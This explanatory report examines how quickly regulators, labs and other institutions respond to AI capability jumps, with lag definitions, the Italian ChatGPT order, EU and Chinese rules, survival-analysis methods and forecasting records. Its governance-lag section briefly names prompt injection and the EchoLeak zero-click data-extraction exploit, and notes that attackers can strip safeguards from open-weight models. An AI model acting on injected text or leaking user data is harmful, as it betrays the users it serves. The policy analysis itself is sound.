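# How quickly institutions have responded to unexpected jumps in AI capability

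## What is response latency, and why compare it with the time before wide use?

Response latency is the time an institution takes to act after something changes in the field it oversees. In artificial intelligence, the change is usually a capability jump, which is a marked rise in what AI systems can do, tied to a dated paper, demonstration or release. A jump is also a capability surprise if it came earlier or was larger than recorded forecasts or institutional plans assumed. The institution may be a company, a standards body, a parliament or a security agency, and its action may be anything from a warning to a law.

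Italy's response to ChatGPT is a well-dated example. OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. On 30 March 2023, 120 days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through the service. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company blocked Italian users.

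Other figures are just as defensible as 120 days. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority opened its inquiry after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Its March order came ten days after that fault. The choice of end event changes the figure even more. The March order was provisional, as Associated Press (2023) reported when the authority made it public a day later. The final decision, with a €15 million fine, came on 2 November 2024, 703 days after launch, and the Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Garante therefore took ten days, four months or nearly two years, depending on the start and end events. A lag means little without those two events and the institution concerned. The Garante's 120 days don't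 show how long OpenAI took to change anything, or how long the European Union's lawmakers, who were negotiating a general AI law in the same months, took to respond.

### How the terms fit together

The natural starting date is the first signal, the earliest dated evidence of a capability. The date should be recorded along with who could see the evidence, because a lab may have a result months before outside specialists read about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. An outside institution may therefore start late through no fault of its own.

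Recognition lag is the time from the chosen starting date to an institution's first formal acknowledgement of the capability. Response lag is the time from that acknowledgement to a substantive action, such as a rule in force or a changed release decision. Added together they give total lag. Lead time is the time from the first signal to wide deployment, and the difference between the two is the response margin:

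response margin = lead time − total lag

Both quantities must start from the same date. A negative margin means that the response came after wide deployment.

In the Italian case, we can treat ChatGPT's launch as the first signal and 100 million users as wide deployment. ChatGPT reached that number in two months, while Facebook took four and a half years, according to Tekla Emborg's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

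| Term | From | To | Italian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition lag | Starting date | First formal acknowledgement | 110 to 120 days |
| Response lag | Acknowledgement | Substantive action | 10 days at most |
| Total lag | Starting date | Substantive action | 120 days |
| Lead time | First signal | Wide deployment | About 60 days |
| Response margin | Substantive action | Wide deployment | About −60 days |

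The split between recognition and response is uncertain because the inquiry opened at some point between the fault and the order. The margin is also rough because the 100 million users were worldwide. The Garante was also enforcing privacy law, which is different from reacting to what the model could do.

Let S be the date of the first signal, A the date of the action and W the date of wide deployment. Lead time is W − S and total lag is A − S, so the margin, which is lead time minus total lag, is W − A. Disputes about when a capability first appeared therefore change the lag and the lead time but not the margin, which depends only on what counts as the action and as wide use. For example, if the Garante's final decision replaces the provisional order as the end event, the margin falls from about −60 days to about −640.

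Some institutions have not responded by the time data collection ends. Statisticians call these cases censored observations. They give only a minimum for the response latency, and leaving them out would make institutions look faster than they are.

*Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972) quotes a passage in which Milton Friedman divided delay in a similar way, into the lags between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. Total lag covers only the first two. Leaving out the third hardly matters in the Italian case, since OpenAI cut off access at once. But an order to repair thousands of computer systems takes effect only as people repair them, so a positive margin can still be too small.

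More recently, Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divided the lag for AI in robots and other machines into three parts. Observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the wait until support reaches the affected workers and regions. Liu counts opening a formal regulatory review as a substantive response, but not public statements or preliminary consultations. The definition of response lag above is stricter and treats a review as only an acknowledgement. Liu also warns that a regulator can react quickly to the deployments it sees and still be far behind if only a small share of deployments are reported.

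### What counts as wide use

A system is widely deployed when a stated large number of people or firms use it, or when anyone can use it outside the developer's control. The kind of system determines which criterion applies.

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. ChatGPT is a chat service built on such a model, and OpenAI could block a whole country because users reach the model through OpenAI's own servers. The number of users measures how widely a service of this kind is deployed.

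An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the developer cannot recall copies of such a model and that attackers can remove its safeguards. Wide deployment therefore begins on the day of release, even if few people have downloaded the model yet. An order like Italy's would not stop any existing copy from running.

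An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal with little or no human oversight by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites. In agentic coding, agents plan, write, run and correct software over many steps. User counts are a poor measure of how far agents have spread, because one person may run many of them.

### Four kinds of institution

AI labs, the companies that develop the models, can delay a release, restrict it to chosen customers or add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. No other institution can act so early, but a lab that holds a model back for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival.

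Standards bodies write agreed technical or managerial procedures. Liu lists two sets of procedures for AI: the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Documents like the NIST framework are soft law, meaning guidance, codes and commitments that no court or regulator enforces directly. They gain force when a legislature or a large customer requires them.

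Legislators and executives make binding rules. A parliament passes statutes, while a government or regulator can often issue orders under existing ones. The Garante is in this group, and it acted quickly in large part because it could use existing law.

Security agencies, which gather intelligence and help defend computer networks, mostly issue warnings and advice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that national security agencies are biased toward secrecy and have traditionally played a limited part in domestic regulation. The dates of some of their responses may never be made public, so they could look slower in the published record than they were.

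Raw lags can't be compared fairly across these groups. An agency might write a non-binding warning in a week, while a statute that binds every company in a market might take three years.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than law. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technologies were developing faster and faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down, with legislation gridlocked and courts notoriously slow. According to Marchant, this leaves some problems under increasingly outdated rules and others without meaningful oversight.

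The European Union's AI Act shows how this happens. According to *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024), the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it was approved in March 2024, with provisions due to apply between 6 and 36 months after publication. The proposal addressed AI systems designed for specific purposes. It did not define general-purpose AI models, the Act's eventual term for models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products. During the negotiations, ChatGPT appeared and lawmakers added provisions for such models. Reuel and Undheim think the timing was fortunate, because the Act might have been largely ineffective against these models if they had taken off after enactment. Bengio and colleagues observe more generally that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically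 takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, one respondent called the claim that regulation lags "an old argument and not universally true", and gave technology-neutral law such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, as a counterexample. Italy's response supports this. The Garante acted under the GDPR, which had applied since 2018, so it needed no new law, and most of the 120 days passed before the inquiry opened. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking. If it is right, a long lag is sometimes a sensible choice, and a table of lags cannot by itself show which institutions performed badly.

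### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether a late response does harm depends on what becomes harder during the delay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that early in a technology's life people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

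*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and why the technology is hard to change later. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people use it at scale. By then, it has businesses and users with an interest in keeping it as it is. Slow institutions use up whatever time there was to act early, so *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as compounding this dilemma. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related "evidence dilemma" for AI policy, in which early action can entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

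Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error and managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up, but they did catch up, partly because the pollutants were familiar even where the technology was new. The record is poorer for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI models well.

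Response latency is measured against the time before wide use because wide use roughly marks the point at which control becomes difficult. An institution that takes a year to respond to a capability that needs three years to spread acts two years before that point, but even a one-month response is late if the capability spreads in a week.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available the adaptation buffer, meaning the time between an ability's appearance in the most advanced models and its arrival in widely available ones. The buffer exists because reaching a new level of performance is very expensive at first, and then the cost of reproducing it drops quickly. Toner estimates that often only a couple of years separate a task that needs a world-class computing cluster from one that runs on a high-end gaming chip. Developers and governments can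 lengthen the buffer by modestly delaying wide availability or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Delay increases the margin directly by moving W later. An earlier forecast moves S, which cancels out of the margin, so it helps only if some institution uses the warning to act sooner.

The margin needed depends on the defence. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and gave some software makers private access so that they could find and repair flaws first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that these defenders might have needed only a few weeks. Developing vaccines, making infrastructure resilient and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer.

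## How is the lag measured, and what can distort the figure?

There is not yet an agreed method for measuring how long institutions take to respond to a new AI capability. The most direct attempt is an analysis posted online in 2026, whose author dated the responses of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China to six capability milestones. These included ChatGPT and GPT-4, the more capable model OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Others were in autonomous vehicles and protein structure prediction, where the milestone was Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.

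For each milestone, T0 is the date of the announcement, T1 is the date a jurisdiction first formally recognised the capability, and T2 is the date of that jurisdiction's first binding rule. Recognition lag (T1 − T0) and response lag (T2 − T1) mean nearly the same as before, except that only a binding rule ends the response lag, not a security agency's warning, a voluntary standard or a company's decision to hold back a model. Data collection ran to 31 December 2025, and any case without a binding rule by then stayed open.

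| Jurisdiction | Median, announcement to binding rule | Single cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.2 months, or 31 with milestones combined | GPT-4 5.0; ChatGPT 8.5; autonomous vehicles 9.5 |
| European Union | Between 32.1 and 62.2 months | |
| United States | Not reached | Autonomous vehicles 24 |
| United Kingdom | Not reached | |

The US and UK have no median lag because too few of their cases had ended. No jurisdiction had a binding rule aimed at systems like AlphaFold 2. The author concluded that governments often recognise new capabilities quickly but are slow to turn that recognition into binding law. China was fastest on every milestone for which it had a rule. That ranking is probably right, but the sizes of the lags are much less certain.

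### Checking the figures

China's lags of 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4 almost certainly end at the same rule, the Interim Measures for generative AI services. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital policy changes, the measures came into force on 15 August 2023, 258 days after ChatGPT's launch and 154 days after GPT-4's. GPT-4 has the shorter lag only because it came out closer to that single response. A model released on 14 August would have had a lag of one day. The author warns of this effect for the EU, where the AI Act counts as the response to several milestones, and the same warning applies to the Chinese figures.

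The EU's two figures seem to have a similar origin. The lower figure, 32.1 months, matches the time from ChatGPT's launch to 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. The higher figure, 62.2 months, matches the time to the same day from 28 May 2020, when OpenAI researchers published the paper on GPT-3, an earlier language model. If the figures were calculated this way, the range reflects one rule counted from two starting dates and does not measure how much EU responses vary.

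GPT-3 may also explain why China has two medians that differ by a factor of three. The longer one comes from a version of the analysis that merges some milestones, which may have treated all the language models as one case starting with GPT-3. China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-generated media, came into force on 10 January 2023 (Sheehan, 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*), about 31 months after the GPT-3 paper. With 9.5 months for autonomous vehicles and an open case for protein prediction, the median would be 31 months. This grouping is a guess, but it fits the longer median. With six milestones at most, the choice of which to count separately can move the median from under a year to more than two and a half years.

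The EU recognition date is harder to defend. The author took the Commission's proposal of April 2021 as the first recognition of both ChatGPT and GPT-4, which gives recognition lags of about −19 and −23 months. A lag can be negative if lawmakers anticipate a capability, but the 2021 proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models, so it can hardly count as acknowledging what they could do.

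This choice doesn't change the total lag, only how it is split between recognition and response. For ChatGPT, a recognition lag of −19.3 months and a response lag of 51.4 months add up to 32.1 months. More than a third of the response lag came before ChatGPT existed. If the EU had recognised the capability three months after launch, the response lag would be 29 months. The EU may still be quick to recognise new capabilities and slow to make laws, but these figures make the difference look larger than it is.

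### Change without a launch date

The start of the lag is harder to date for warehouse robots than for ChatGPT, which has a launch date, because robots enter warehouses one site at a time. Their effects also may not appear in the usual statistics. Liu gives the example of mobile robots that take over transport inside a warehouse while workers continue picking, packing and checking. The jobs remain, so employment figures hardly change, even though the tasks, pace and hours do.

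For this reason Liu gives indicators for each of the three lags. Those for observational lag are how often operators report deployments, how late the reports arrive and what share of deployments they cover. Actions that can mark the end of institutional lag include a regulatory review, retraining and intervention by a competition authority. Distributive lag starts when effects on wages, hours or regional employment become measurable.

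Under Liu's test, a response is substantive if it does at least one of four things:

- changes an enforceable obligation
- starts a formal regulatory or competition review
- activates a funded adjustment mechanism
- delivers material support

The test's advantage is that it is fixed before anyone looks at a case. Its weak point is the second item, because a review can run for years and change nothing. Since institutional lag starts at a *verified* signal, a regulator that verifies slowly can still appear to respond quickly. The delay is counted as observational lag instead, so the two figures have to appear together. They can't always be added. Liu notes that the lags often follow one another but need not, since workers can come under pressure even where authorities observe deployment well.

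Liu also suggests a way to set the starting date in advance. In the warehouse example, a review would begin once the robots' operating hours had risen by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks had fallen by more than 10%. Liu chose these thresholds for illustration and has no data to support them. Still, such a threshold would prevent researchers from picking a starting date after they know the outcome.

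### A logistic model of the delay

Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, modelled the lag instead of collecting cases. The model has two logistic curves, S-shaped curves that rise slowly at first, then quickly, and level off near a ceiling. One represents the spread of the technology, S(t), and the other the coverage of institutions, I(t). Both run from 0 to 1, and t is the number of years since ChatGPT's launch:

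S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.386(t − 1)))

I(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−n(t − (L + D/2)))), where n = 2 ln 9 / D

L is the time until rules begin to take hold, which Kim defines as 10% coverage, and D is the time coverage then takes to reach 90%. Kim based both values on the EU AI Act. L is 1.67 years, the 610 days from ChatGPT's launch to the Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024, and D is the two years from then until the Act's general application. The "social burden" is the total area between the curves over 15 years, counting only periods when technology is ahead of institutions.

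Kim found that starting a year earlier cut the burden by 64.2%, while shortening the rollout from two years to one cut it by 30.3%. Kim concluded that early timing matters about twice as much as fast enforcement.

Most of this result follows from how Kim set up the curves. The institutional curve reaches its midpoint at L + D/2, so cutting L by a year moves the midpoint by a year, while cutting D by a year moves it by six months. In the baseline, the midpoints of the two curves are 1.67 years apart, and the burden is roughly proportional to that gap. Cutting L by a year should therefore reduce the burden by about 60%, and cutting D by a year should reduce it by about 30%, which is close to the simulated figures. The ratio also depends on Kim's decision to end L at 10% coverage. If L had ended at 50% coverage, a faster rollout would not have moved the midpoint at all.

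The technology curve is just as much an assumption. Its growth rate comes from the computing power used to train AI models, which Kim takes to double every six months and assumes turns into social impact without friction. With the midpoint set at one year, the technology is already 20% diffused on the day of ChatGPT's launch. The model also leaves out the harm of making rules before anyone knows what they should contain, which is half of the Collingridge dilemma. Kim describes the percentages as illustrations of a structure, not predictions. The area between the curves is still a useful idea, because a lag of a given length does more harm when use is already widespread. But the simulation is very weak evidence that governments should favour early starts over quick rollouts.

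### Where the clock starts

Medical researchers have had similar trouble measuring lags. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to reach patients. Few were comparable, because they used different start and end points. Three sources arrived at 17 years, but they measured different parts of the process, and one added up estimates from separate studies. Averages also hid wide variation. In newborn care, going from early research to an advance took 13 years in one case and 21 in another.

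The starting date causes the same kind of problem for AI. In the working paper *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, Wedd (2026) proposes an index built from four dates: when a failure is first documented, when a non-binding framework appears, when a law is enacted and when it can be enforced. The index is the sum of the three intervals between these dates, so the two middle dates cancel out and only the first and last affect the total.

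Wedd measures the AI lag from September 2022, when researchers documented prompt injection, an attack in which text fed to a model overrides its instructions. By March 2026 no jurisdiction had enforced a law specifically requiring developers to protect against it, so the lag exceeded 40 months and was still growing. Wedd contrasts this with a lag of about 4.5 months in aviation, from the Lion Air crash in October 2018 to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

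That comparison starts the AI clock at a research paper and the aviation clock at a fatal crash. If the AI clock also started at a failure in a working product, it could begin with EchoLeak, an exploit that Wedd dates to January 2025 and that could extract data without any action by the user. The lag, still open in March 2026, would then be about 14 months. The end events don't match either, since grounding one aircraft type requires much less than passing a new law about one kind of attack. Wedd's nuclear example doesn't fit the index. It dates the documentation of the Three Mile Island accident to a report of October 1979, three months after the July shutdown that serves as the response, so the formula would give a negative lag. The four months in Wedd's comparison run from the accident itself.

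Wedd is right that companies often discover a weakness months before anyone publishes it, so lags counted from public documents understate the whole delay. They may still be fair measures of how quickly an outside regulator responded, since it couldn't have known earlier. Reporting two lags would be better in such cases, one from the developer's first evidence and one from the public's.

### Where it stops

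The response margin avoids part of this problem because the starting date cancels out, but it still depends on which of many possible events is chosen as the end.

| End event | Date | Days after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| China's deep synthesis rules in force | 10 January 2023 | 41 |
| Draft of China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| The same measures adopted | 10 July 2023 | 222 |
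| The same measures in force | 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| Political agreement on the EU AI Act | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| AI Act in force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| AI Act applies generally | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |

China took less than half as long as the EU if both lags are measured to entry into force, and about a quarter as long if the EU's is instead measured to the date its rules for general-purpose models applied. The process continues beyond the last row. Liu notes that, after amendments in 2026, some provisions on high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 and others from August 2028. The Garante's order against ChatGPT was binding and took effect inside the EU after 120 days, but the six-milestone analysis excludes it from the EU's lag because it was issued under an older law.

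*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) warns that loose definitions of AI regulation can leave people believing they are safer than they are. Such definitions also distort comparisons of lag between countries. If a strategy paper counts as regulation in one country and only an enforceable duty counts in another, the first will look faster even if both governments act at the same speed.

Sometimes the recorded date is wrong. The six-milestone analysis puts China's draft measures about 170 days after ChatGPT, but the correct figure is 132. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, is a standard source for such studies. Its entry for the same measures, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists 10 July 2024 as the date of proposal and 10 July 2023 as the date of enactment. A lag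 calculated from these dates would be minus one year, when the true interval was 90 days. A negative lag is easy to spot, but an error of a few months in the other direction would pass unnoticed.

Researchers have to estimate missing dates. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI models, has a procedure worth copying. If a paper gave no date for its tests, the auditors used 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. They registered this rule in advance and then recalculated their results with other defaults and on three different scales of AI capability. Researchers could use the same method for the Garante's inquiry, which opened on an unknown day within a ten-day range. The choice of date hardly matters in that case, but the range might be a year for a security agency that keeps its first assessment secret.

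### Cases that are still open

Five invented cases show how far censored observations can move a median. Three ended after 5, 9 and 24 months, and two were still open when data collection stopped, at 33 and 36 months. The usual tool for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which tracks the share of cases still waiting. Each time a response occurs, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of the remaining cases that did not end at that point:

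| Month | Cases waiting just before | Responses | Share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 24 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median is the first time at which the share of cases still open falls to half or below, here 24 months. If we drop the two open cases, the median of the remaining 5, 9 and 24 months is 9. The institutions then look more than twice as fast, even though the three completed responses haven't changed.

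If the third case had also stayed open, the share would have stopped at 60% and there would be no median to report. The six-milestone analysis has no median for the US or the UK for this reason. Their missing medians indicate slow responses, and a reader who skips the blanks would compare only China and the EU.

The estimator assumes that open cases will end at the same rate as other cases that have waited equally long. That is doubtful for a government that has decided to rely on voluntary commitments, as the US and UK largely did, because its lag may never end. The estimator also assumes that cases are independent. Six milestones in four jurisdictions make 24 cases, but a single Chinese rule closed at least two of them, and the AI Act closed several more. There were far fewer separate responses than cases, so any margin of error that ignores the overlap will be too narrow.

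A related error arises when researchers start from the responses and work backwards. If they collect enacted laws and measure how long each one took, they leave out the laws that have yet to pass. Epidemiologists call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an early 2020 estimate that put the mean time from COVID-19 infection to symptoms at 3.49 days. Correcting for people who had been infected but had not yet fallen ill raised it to 4.69 days. The error grows when new cases are multiplying and delays are long, and it could halve the estimate in simulated epidemics of that kind. AI milestones have been arriving quickly and laws take years, so a list of enacted AI laws probably has the same bias.

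In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 US federal documents from AGORA and found that several of the enacted ones had taken more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, with a maximum of 664 days. These intervals exclude bills that never passed, however long they waited. They also start at the proposal, when much of the delay may already be over. The 664 days are therefore neither an upper limit nor a typical lag. Measuring the response to every capability milestone from the date of that milestone, and including cases that are still open, avoids these problems.

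### Which cases get counted

People who choose milestones by hand tend to choose famous ones. ChatGPT is on every list, partly because it provoked so many governments to act. Capabilities that drew no reaction are easier to forget, and leaving them out makes institutions look fast. An author looking for examples of failure can instead make institutions look slow. The six-milestone analysis is better than most in this respect because it includes AlphaFold 2, to which no jurisdiction had responded with a binding rule. But six cases chosen by hand can't show how governments respond to capability jumps in general.

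GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which studies how long European users wait for new models, shows another way to choose cases. The researchers collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, so the data included releases with no delay as well as the well-known delayed ones. They also examined the size of the delay separately from how far regulation was responsible for it. A study of institutional lag could likewise start from a complete list of models that passed some level of capability, regardless of how governments responded.

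The list of responses needs as much care as the list of milestones. Hung and colleagues point out that AGORA typically excludes general laws that apply to AI without being tailored to it. A search limited to AI-specific laws would miss the GDPR, the legal basis for Italy's order. Responses under existing law are often the quickest, so leaving them out makes institutions look slower than they are.

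### Did the jump cause the response?

A lag calculated from two dates can make a rule look like a response to an event that didn't prompt it. Online face-swap videos prompted China's deep synthesis rules, which cover generated text as well as images and sound, years before ChatGPT's launch. Sheehan dates the draft to January 2022 and the signature to 25 November, five days before OpenAI released the chatbot. The rules came into force 41 days after that release. They could fairly be counted as the first binding rules to apply to ChatGPT-like services, which would give China the fastest response on record. Measured from GPT-4's release, the lag would be −63 days. Because the rules applied to the new capability, they are relevant to how well prepared China was, but not to how quickly its regulators reacted.

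The longest interval that Hung and colleagues found, 664 days, is an even clearer case, because the document behind it wasn't written in response to a capability jump. It is a section of a flood-forecasting act that sets up a fellowship for hydrology research and mentions AI as a possible research priority.

Dated drafts are better evidence of cause. Sheehan started with the finished Chinese regulations and traced their terms and requirements back to the events and debates behind them. The rules on recommendation algorithms began with the Communist Party's concern over news apps that chose stories automatically, which officials were working on from 2017. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms put their riders in danger, and public anger led to provisions on workers' schedules within a year. The regulation came into force in March 2022, so the lag was more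 than four years measured from the concern over news apps, but less than two measured from the article about delivery riders.

Measuring the lag makes more sense for a single provision than for a whole law. The EU AI Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, so a count from April 2021 measures how long the Act took to make. To measure the EU's response to general-purpose models, the count should run from the first draft containing provisions for them to the day those provisions applied.

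## Which capability jumps are the test cases, and who saw them coming?

The test cases for measuring these lags are GPT-3, ChatGPT, three open-weight releases, the rise of agentic coding, and Claude Mythos Preview. In each case, specialists or the developer had evidence of the jump weeks or years before most of the public did.

A capability surprise differs from an adoption surprise, in which people take up a system much faster than expected even though its abilities were already known. Testing new models can reveal a capability surprise early, but it can't predict that a chatbot will gain a million users in five days.

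The best evidence that a capability jump surprised people is a forecast written before it, but few such forecasts exist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also reports that experts' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys in 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so the shift may reflect their surprise. But how the question is framed can by itself move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

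### GPT-3

OpenAI researchers published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Users could get the model to perform a new task by describing it or giving a few examples in the prompt, without further training. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced an API through which other companies' software could send text to the model and receive a completion. It offered the API for "virtually any English language task", but people had to request access. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, companies including Reddit and Quizlet, along with researchers at the Middlebury Institute, had piloted the API before the launch.

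Most people who heard of GPT-3 that summer saw only what these selected users posted online. OpenAI kept a waitlist until 18 November 2021, almost 18 months after the paper, when it let developers in supported countries sign up directly (OpenAI, 2021).

GPT-3 was probably a capability surprise, but it is hard to say how much it surprised specialists because the evidence is mostly people's reactions afterwards. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had produced convincing text in 2019, so the direction was clear, though *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, an article from July 2020, called the new model "a big leap forward". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used surveys of machine learning researchers from 2016 and 2019 to calculate how many milestones AI should have reached if their forecasts were right, and compared that with the number reached. This comparison can show whether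 researchers were too cautious overall, but not whether they expected a model that, like GPT-3, learned tasks from a few examples.

### The forecasts of 2021

The record is much better for the period between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), tested skills that language models were acquiring.

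| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than forecast, but recognition of deliberately distorted images improved more slowly than forecast.

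The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained his MMLU miss, but that the MATH result would very likely have been outside his range anyway. The MATH result also came out on the day the question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have made the miss smaller. But a separate team, Samotsvety, worked without the interface's limits and still expected slower progress. For 2026, it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above the one models had already reached in 2022.

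Forecasters partly adjusted the next year. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the 2023 results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecast. Both results were well within a normal range, and the MATH result was slightly below his median, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats this as another underestimate. The Hypermind crowd's MMLU forecast missed badly for a second year, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in*, even though it closed a month after his and the crowd had more information to draw on.

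By the end of June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, anyone who followed the contest could see from these results that language models were improving faster than professional forecasters had thought plausible.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The launch post (OpenAI, 2022) shows that little of the underlying technology was new. OpenAI started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022 and used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions, with slight differences in how it collected the data. People wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI trained the model towards the answers they preferred. ChatGPT could handle follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and anyone with a browser could try it.

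Developers had used weaker versions of these abilities for at least a year. When OpenAI removed the GPT-3 waitlist in November 2021, it listed its Instruct models among the past year's improvements. A regulator's technical staff could have signed up that day and tested a language model that followed instructions.

The main surprise, even to OpenAI, was the number of users. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool among employees on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the service reached a million users within five days. The Stack's *Could OpenAI's new ChatGPT displace Google?*, published while the service was returning errors, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 1 December that "there is a lot more demand for ChatGPT than we expected".

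Other OpenAI staff gave similar accounts, which Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, collected on ChatGPT's third anniversary. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Forbes that nobody there was very enthusiastic about the chatbot, and the company had shelved it in autumn 2022 before changing its mind in November. John Schulman, who helped build it, had expected it to gain a following but not mainstream popularity. Both men spoke months after the launch, when the story of an accidental success was already well known, so Altman's remark from the day after launch is better evidence.

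*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the end of GPT-4's training 218 days before its release, which would be 8 August 2022. OpenAI's staff therefore had a more capable model to compare ChatGPT with almost four months before the chatbot launched. This may be one reason they found it unremarkable, and it shows how much earlier a lab can learn of a capability jump than the public does.

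ChatGPT was therefore surprising mainly because of how quickly people adopted it. An institution that first noticed language models in December 2022 had missed two and a half years of public evidence of what they could do, but even one that had followed that evidence closely had little reason to expect so many users so soon.

### Open-weight releases

Earlier systems had already shown the capabilities of the three open-weight releases. The releases meant that developers could no longer control who used those capabilities or how.

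Stable Diffusion, which generates images from a written description, became available for download on 22 August 2022. OpenAI had demonstrated similar abilities that April with DALL·E 2, but people could use it only through OpenAI. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, nearly three years after the GPT-3 paper. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers, but around 3 March someone posted them online for anyone to download. The leak's date is less certain than a release date because there was no official announcement.

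The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Willison (2025) traces the spread of such models to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, 130 days before R1.

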